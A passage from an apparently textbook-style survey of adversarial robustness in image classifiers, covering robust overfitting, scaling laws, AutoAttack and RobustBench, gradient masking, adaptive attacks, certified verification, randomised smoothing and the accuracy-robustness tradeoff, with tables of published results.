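Much of TRADES's lead turned out to depend on when training stopped. People usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test performance tends to improve or level off even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training.

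They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table lists accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates.

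| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack, best | ℓ∞ attack, end | ℓ2 attack, best | ℓ2 attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The training attack still works here, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

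The simplest remedy is to use the checkpoint from the best epoch. When Rice and colleagues did this with plain PGD training, the network reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. So a large part of the published improvement of TRADES over earlier PGD training came from comparing a network at its best epoch with one that had been trained for too long.

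Picking the best epoch using test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those instead. On a ResNet-18, the epoch they picked had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% of the epoch that did best on the test images. They then tuned and tested other remedies on the same kind of network.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at end |
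|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images labelled by a standard classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the decline either, and it reduced the peak. Larger networks also overfitted, although their best and final scores were both higher. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images gave a clear gain. Robey and colleagues offer another explanation for the decline, the surrogate loss in the inner problem, but the result with extra images suggests that a shortage of data also limits robust networks.

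### Network size

Training can also fail because the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second. After standard training it classified images accurately, but after PGD training it gave every image the same label.

The adversarial training objective can favour a network that ignores the image. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a loss of log 10, or 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't bring its average worst-case loss below 2.30, ignoring the image is optimal.

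Robust classification needs more capacity because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole ball of images around each training example. A straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the squares around them. Larger networks reached a lower robust loss. On CIFAR-10, the wide network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, but its robust accuracy was only about 2 points higher than the narrow network's. Mądry and colleagues called this level of robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

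### Scaling up

Later work added much more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much robustness could improve with larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to generate up to 100 million more for each experiment. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. The training used ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, and a running average of the parameters.

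They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the loss well for two image generators that were not used to fit it.

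The law implied that, with good synthetic images, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous best network, which scored 70.7% under AutoAttack, was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.6%. The study's best network was trained on 500 million samples and scored 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

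Further scaling looks unpromising. Even for synthetic images of perfect quality, the estimated floor E was about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network, and they estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across roughly nine orders of magnitude, assumes the same formula holds throughout, and comes from one family of networks on one dataset. A better architecture or training method would have its own curve, so the estimate is stronger evidence that current methods are inefficient than that 90% is a hard limit.

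### People and the attacked images

Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. AutoAttack made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these altered images to three members of their team, and later showed them the originals. The three members' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the plateau in the scaling law. GPT-4 would have scored 85.3%.

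The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four testers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the testers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image resemble that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy would rise from 73.7% to 79.5%.

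Tramèr and colleagues had found that perturbations could change the correct label of MNIST images, but at much larger budgets. This study finds the same problem in small colour photographs at the usual budget of 8/255. The network's robustness probably contributes. In earlier experiments cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. An attack may have to change what the picture shows to change such a network's answer.

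Three testers from the research team are a small sample, and some of the originals were hard to recognise before the attack. The attack also targeted the network, so the 90.5% doesn't measure human robustness, and images designed to fool people might lower their score further. The match between this figure and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence. The 727 images are still good evidence that a perfect score on this benchmark would require some answers that people would call wrong.

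### The best results so far

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, raised the record CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. It modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their average values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that this was still the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, and that MeanSparse networks also led the leaderboard's other three rankings.

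| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. The earlier figure of 45.8% was measured with a weaker attack, so the real gain is somewhat larger. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and it's unclear from the leaderboard whether any later network has beaten these results without being submitted.

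### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy without the accuracy that a standard network would get. Bunzel compared each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with the best standard model on the same dataset, and with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in clean accuracy for each comparison, in percentage points.

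| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Behind best standard model | Behind similar architecture | Behind identical architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best standard model matters to someone choosing between available models, but it overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers performance. The best standard models also have newer architectures, and some were trained on far more data. Comparing models with the same architecture removes the first difference and gives a gap about half to two-thirds as large.

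Even the matched gap is only approximate. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody has published a standard score for the exact one. For example, the leading ℓ2 network on CIFAR-10 appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points, but that counterpart is shallower and its layers are half as wide. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking used extra training data, which would probably have helped a standard network too. On ImageNet, the reference scores come from older training recipes even when newer ones exist. The extra data and the older recipes both make the matched gap look smaller than it is.

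The averages include many old models, and the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, while those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best standard model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ ranking are 5.9 points behind the best standard model, about half the average gap. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust are still 21 points behind.

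Some of the remaining loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at CIFAR-10 training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could flip them. Using smaller perturbations on these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness but did affect its clean accuracy. On the other images, smaller perturbations greatly reduced robustness. Training with full-size perturbations on the images nearest the boundary therefore seems to complicate the boundary while adding little robustness.

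Wang and colleagues based a training method on this result. It uses a smaller, fixed budget for images near the boundary and adds a term to make the network's predictions change gradually between two altered versions of the same image. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, it achieved a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard training methods, including TRADES.

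## Measuring the robustness of a fixed model

To measure a finished model's robustness, an evaluator holds θ fixed and searches for a small perturbation of each test image that causes an error. This is the inner maximisation without the outer minimisation. A white-box attack needs the model's parameters, but it works the same way however they were chosen. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran the same attacks on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with standard training and seven with defences ranging from adversarial training to compressing each image before classifying it.

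### Upper and lower bounds

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out. Evaluators therefore bound it from both sides. If a certificate proves that the model classifies an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, then no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. So every certified image is robust, and every robust image survives any given attack. Counting the images in each group gives

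certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. One attack fools it on 30 of the 90, which leaves 60. A second attack fools it on 25 of the 90, including five that the first attack missed, so 55 images survive both. A verification program then proves that 40 of these are robust. The model's robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore between 40% and 55%, because the status of the other 15 is unknown. Further attacks can only lower the upper bound, and a better proof method can only raise the lower one. Averaging the two attacks' results would give an upper bound of 62.5%, which is needlessly loose because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

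The upper and lower bounds can be close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network that its developers had trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy under attack was 93.96% and its certified accuracy was 93.32%, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. For networks trained without certification in mind, the lower bound is often far too low, so the RobustBench leaderboard reports only upper bounds.

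### Why the training loss is not an evaluation

Adversarial training computes a loss on attacked images at every update. A low loss at the end of training may only mean that the network has adapted to the training attack, as happens in catastrophic overfitting, so it isn't a reliable measure of robustness.

The training loss also comes from the training images, so it can keep falling during robust overfitting. Most of the losses in an average over the last epoch come from earlier versions of the network, because the parameters change after every batch. An evaluation needs the final parameters, new images and a stronger attack than the one used in training.

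### AutoAttack

PGD is the usual starting point, but its result depends on settings that the evaluator has to choose. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss typically stops rising after a few steps, so a large number of steps doesn't show that an attack is strong. They designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point found so far.
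- **APGD with the DLR loss** replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It uses the gradients of the scores themselves.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

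The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) addresses a numerical weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and the other two classes have scores of 7 and 4. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. If we multiply all the scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss is

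−(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This equals −3/6 = −0.5 with the original scores and −300/600 = −0.5 with the multiplied ones. It becomes positive when the model misclassifies the input. The version that aims at a chosen class has a slightly different denominator, but multiplying the scores doesn't change its value either.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at a budget of about 8/255, for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and four other published defences, labelled A to D.

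| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| A | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| B | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| C | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| D | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

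Used alone, each of the four attacks would have been badly misleading on at least one of these models. The cross-entropy attack hardly affects A, which has no robustness. FAB never succeeds against D, and Square Attack leaves C's accuracy at 71.4%. On B, the combined figure is lower than any single attack's because different attacks succeed on different images. The DLR attack was the most dependable across all the models tested, and never left accuracy more than 12 percentage points above the best attack's result.

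Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it finds the worst case.

### What RobustBench excludes

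The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test, which makes sense only for models on which AutoAttack works. Croce and colleagues therefore admit a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. A model that first rounds pixel values to a few levels would fail this condition.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also changes what robust accuracy means, since the model may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
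- It doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also exclude some methods that may be sound. They preferred a leaderboard with reliable figures to one open to every defence, and said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appeared.

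AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model admitted to the leaderboard. On Defence D, the sign of failure was that Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks, although it uses the least information about the model. When Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

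### The smallest successful perturbation

A test at one budget measures accuracy only at that budget, and the choice of 8/255 is largely a convention. An evaluator can instead search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose these perturbations have sizes 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14 for five images, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the model misclassifies the original image. Accuracy is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds the budget, so it is 80% at a budget of 2, 60% at 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 12. One search per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. An attack built for a fixed budget can produce the same curve if the evaluator repeats it at different budgets to find the smallest one that works for each image.

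Which of two models is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues used PGD without a random start to attack a network with certified training and another that adds random noise inside the network. The median smallest successful perturbation was 0.016 for the certified network and 0.018 for the noisy one, so the noisy network does better at budgets between these values. At 8/255, or 0.031, the certified network was more accurate, with 34.3% against 23.5%. The attack did not average over the noise, so it may have overstated the noisy network's robustness.

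Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, proposed replacing single-budget tests with such curves. They collected seven minimum-norm attacks and took the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, so they limited the number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one. A greedy algorithm then builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whatever most reduces the gap between the set's curve and the frontier per extra query. They chose the sets using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each.

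The table compares the largest set, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack on those 13 models. AutoAttack stops once it fools the model, so the number of queries it used varied from about 200 to 7,000.

| Norm | Models where the new set did at least as well, whole curve | Same, at the standard budget | Average advantage at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
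| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

The new set is clearly stronger for ℓ2, where even the version limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on every model. For ℓ∞, the norm most papers use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budget, by 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000. The comparison over whole curves is somewhat biased towards the new set, because AutoAttack's curve had to be pieced together from about ten budgets.

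Model rankings changed a great deal with ε. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range of budgets, and under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet all 10 moved by at least two. Some of this movement is inevitable, because a ranking at a tiny budget mostly reflects clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues instead rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every image. This avoids choosing a budget, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter for a particular use, and the score depends on which other models are in the pool.

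They also suggest that, to save queries, a developer could reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. The new model's curve can only fall further as the attack gets more queries. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that the new model is worse, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve too.

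All the attacks in the pool use gradients. Scionis and colleagues state that their method therefore can't faithfully evaluate models whose gradients are misleading.

### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences that mask their gradients by design. They identified three causes of this masking and developed attacks that overcome each one.

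Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.621 both become 0.6, so the gradient is zero, but a larger change, to 0.66, still alters the classifier's input, to 0.7. The attacker runs the full model, including the rounding, to compute its output, but computes gradients as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. These gradients are approximate, but accurate enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Leaving the rounding out of both computations works much less well, because the attacker is then targeting a different model.

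Other defences resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network, so a gradient from one run may not help the attacker on the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random draws and looks for a perturbation that works on average.

A third group first cleans each image by running a long optimisation. Gradients computed through hundreds of repeated operations tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker therefore searches only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, generating them with a function whose gradients are well behaved.

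Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without certificates, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks that Athalye and colleagues developed defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the original papers had set. Four of the defeated defences fell to 0% accuracy and two to 5% and 9%, while the partly defeated one fell to 55%. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

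### Adaptive attacks

These attacks were adaptive, meaning that each was designed for the particular defence under test. Papers proposing defences then began to include adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed that these were often too weak. They circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the papers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated.

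The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate variety, so they don't show what share of all published defences could be broken. But inventors of a defence have a reason to stop looking for stronger attacks once their own attack fails, and defences have continued to appear more robust than they are. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites 2025 work on defences that use an image generator to remove perturbations before classification. Their apparent robustness collapsed when attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough samples to account for the defences' randomness.

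AutoAttack is automatic by design, and in practice it complements manual analysis of individual defences. It makes results comparable and catches many weak evaluations with little effort, particularly for ordinary networks that meet RobustBench's conditions. For a new kind of defence, someone still needs to work out how it might cause the attack to miss adversarial examples.

### Extreme confidence

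A model's gradients can become useless without any special component. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* showed this in 2024 with text classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, changes the confidence but never the predicted label. A very low temperature makes the model almost certain of every prediction.

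The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words in the review. The last column gives accuracy after the attacker has recalibrated the model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| The same model at a very low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
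| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The first two models give the same label to every possible review, so their true robustness must be the same. The attack did worse on the second because it chooses words based on changes in the model's probabilities, which were very small. This problem affects black-box attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

The overconfidence of the last two models was unintended. Experiments showed that it came from a step in both training methods that rescales the gradient to a standard length before each update. Without this step, PGD training gave 19.9% under the same attack, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from miscalibration. The results for DDi, Latorre and colleagues' method for combining several adversarial examples, concern its use on text, so they do not directly undermine its results on images.

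To recalibrate, the attacker picks the temperature that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels on a set of clean examples. The attacker then runs the attack on the rescaled copy and tries the altered reviews on the original model. Recalibration didn't strengthen the attack on a model that the experimenters had made underconfident, with a confidence of about 50.00007% in each answer. The model's accuracy was 21.0% under the plain attack and 21.9% after recalibration. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack does best lowered the accuracy to 17.8%.

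AutoAttack's DLR loss guards against the same fault in image classifiers. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack and only 41.2% under the DLR attack. The model's scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient vanished, and dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

### Signs of a failed attack

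An evaluator can often detect a failed attack by comparing two results whose order is known in advance. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.
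- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points around an image.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful, even though it allows every perturbation that the smaller one did.

It also helps to rescale the model's scores, as above, and to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. A flat curve is less informative, because PGD with a badly chosen step size also levels off.

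Passing these tests does not show that an attack has found the worst case. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat checking for them as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which examines defences that add random noise to the network. Although any one sign is good evidence that the attack failed, the absence of all five is only weak evidence that it succeeded.

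### Exact verification

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every perturbation in the set. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, we can in principle compute the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The network is linear once we fix which units are active, so the input space divides into regions with a different linear function in each. Within one region, finding the smallest such perturbation is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Solving it in every region and taking the smallest result would give the exact minimum for the image.

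A network can have too many regions to search them all. With only 1,000 ReLU units, it has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, though many can't occur. Croce, Rauber and Hein turned the idea into an attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), by solving the problem in 400 or 500 regions near the best adversarial example found so far. Their method handled networks with more than 2.5 million units, but because it skips most regions, it gives only an upper bound on robustness. The attack showed that standard attacks had overstated the ℓ2 robustness of several networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, in some cases by a wide margin.

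Bounds like those used in certified training also work on a finished network, since they require only its parameters. They are usually loose unless training aimed to tighten them, and a loose bound may certify almost nothing even when the network is fairly robust. Failure to certify an image is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists. Certificates can also be wrong because of bugs in the verification software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

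### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains certificates for large networks by changing the classifier. It takes a classifier f and defines a new one:

g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. A small shift in x changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so it can change the probability of each label only slightly.

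Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind. Suppose f gives the top label to noisy copies of x with probability p, which is above one half. Then g gives the same label at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The worst case is an f with a flat boundary. If x lies 0.64 from such a boundary, noise leaves it on the correct side 90% of the time. At the boundary itself the chance is 50%, and beyond it g changes its answer.

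Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator classifies many noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked on that dataset. A perturbation with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

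Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only ℓ2 balls. Researchers have used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also cites a series of negative results about the method. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the certificate to adversarial examples, measuring the strength of each by the radius of the ball around it in which g provably keeps giving the wrong label.

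The certificate applies to g, not to f. Suppose f misclassifies only a very thin slice of the input space right next to x. Random noise almost never lands in the slice, so p is close to 1 and g gets a large certified radius. An attacker who can query f directly can still fool it with a tiny step into the slice. Smoothing therefore can't show that an existing model is robust. To benefit from the certificate, the model's owner has to replace f with g, which runs f many times for each prediction and is useful only if f classifies noisy images well.

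## Why training for accuracy leaves robustness undetermined

Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered inputs only, so two models can have the same clean loss and very different robust losses.

Suppose a dataset has two features. The first always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the second is 0 in every example. A linear classifier computes the score x₁ + c·x₂. Because x₂ is always 0, c does not affect the clean loss. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1, the worst margin is 1 − 0.1(1 + |c|). With c = 0 the margin is 0.9 and robust accuracy is 100%, but with c = 20 the margin is −1.1 and robust accuracy is 0%. More data of the same kind would not determine c, and gradient descent would leave it at its starting value because the gradient with respect to c is proportional to x₂ and therefore 0.

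Real networks show a milder version of this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used standard training on MNIST for two convolutional networks of different sizes. Both classified every training image correctly, and their clean test accuracies were 99.2% and 99.5%. Under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, the smaller network scored 59.8% and the larger one 86.0%. A third MNIST network, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), scored 99.3% on clean images and 29.5% under attack at the same ε, though the attack may have been stronger. Across the three networks, clean accuracy varies by 0.3 points and accuracy under attack by more than 50.

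So models with high accuracy on clean inputs can vary widely in robustness. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that high accuracy can rule out robustness.

### When accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a general version of the two-classifier example given earlier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. Any classifier whose clean error is at most e then has a robust accuracy of at most

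e · p / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a clean accuracy of at least 99% caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a clean accuracy of at least 96% caps it at 76%.

The proof uses a single attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so they have the same distribution as the weak features of the opposite class. An attacked input with label +1 and strong feature +1 is then indistinguishable from a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets such attacked inputs right only as often as it gets those clean inputs wrong.

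With p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, which would use up its whole 1% of errors. It is then right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is right. These make up 95% of all attacked inputs, so they contribute at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to its accuracy under attack. Making some of its errors on the other clean inputs instead would lower the accuracy it could reach under attack.

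The adversary's budget can be small. If η is 3/√d, averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy. With d = 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03 and a budget of 0.06 is enough, while the strong feature has size 1.

The theorem covers every classifier, however it was trained and however much data it had, so the conflict comes from the distribution. A companion theorem about training assumes slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p of at most 0.975. Under these conditions, the linear classifier that minimises the usual support vector machine loss has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case version of that loss makes both accuracies equal to p. For this distribution, standard training does determine robustness, which is almost zero, because relying on the weak features is the best way to reduce the clean loss.

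### Are real images like this?

Yang and colleagues replied that the standard image datasets are different. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest pair within training set | Attack budget |
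|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so an adversary can't move images from two classes to the same point. On MNIST, this remains true at the more common budget of 0.3.

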